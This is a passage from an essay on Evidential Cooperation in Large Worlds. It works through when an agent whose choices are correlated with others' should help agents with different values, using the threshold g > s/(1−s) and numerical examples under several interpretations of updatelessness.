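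Estimates of the stakes are rough. According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Oesterheld thinks that acting on ECL helps his values about as much as giving the agents who share his values and decide as he does 1.5 to 5 times their resources. If those agents are correlated mostly with one another, as DiGiovanni suggests, the multiplier should be much closer to 1.

### When to help the other side

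Suppose that a person accepts the numerical example, with equal correlations, and has to decide how good an opportunity must be before she helps the other side. Let g be what the other side gains for each unit her own side gives up. If a share s of agents have her values, she should help when

g > s/(1 − s).

If she treats how updateless to be as a choice of policy, she first has to decide whether the policy may depend on her values. If she sets her values aside, s is 50% and she helps whenever g is above 1. If she uses them, s is 82% and she helps only if g is above about 4.6. She also has a reason to decide soon, before she learns something that weakens the correlation.

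If she treats it as a question about what exists, she should try to find out whether the universe contains both kinds of region. If it does, she helps whenever g is above 1, even though she updates. If there is only one kind and she doesn't know which, the threshold is 4.6. If she learned that 90% of all agents shared her values and that nothing else existed, the threshold would rise to 9.

If it is a question about what matters to her, the answer depends on how much she cares about her values being realized in a universe she believes isn't real. Suppose she is certain of the 90% and can give the other side 3 units for each unit she gives up. Cooperating then means a net loss to her values of 0.6 units per agent in the real universe, and would have meant a net gain of 2.6 in the other. Since the prior gave both universes the same probability, she cooperates if she cares more than 0.6/2.6,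 or about 23%, as much about the other universe as about her own. Someone who cared only about real places would refuse, and could do so without being wrong about the cosmology or the correlation.

In practice, few people could estimate g closely enough to tell 3 from 5. Oesterheld recommends general measures, such as promoting cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our descendants, who will know more about distant agents, take up ECL. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also advises leaving the details for later and favouring acts that help many sets of values and barely set back our own, including work to make powerful AI systems cooperative. When the other side gains 100 for every 1 given up, someone in any of these positions has reason to help, unless her choices are almost uncorrelated with those of agents who hold other values. At 3 to 1, she helps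 if she sets her own values aside, but not if she updates on them in a universe with only one kind of region.
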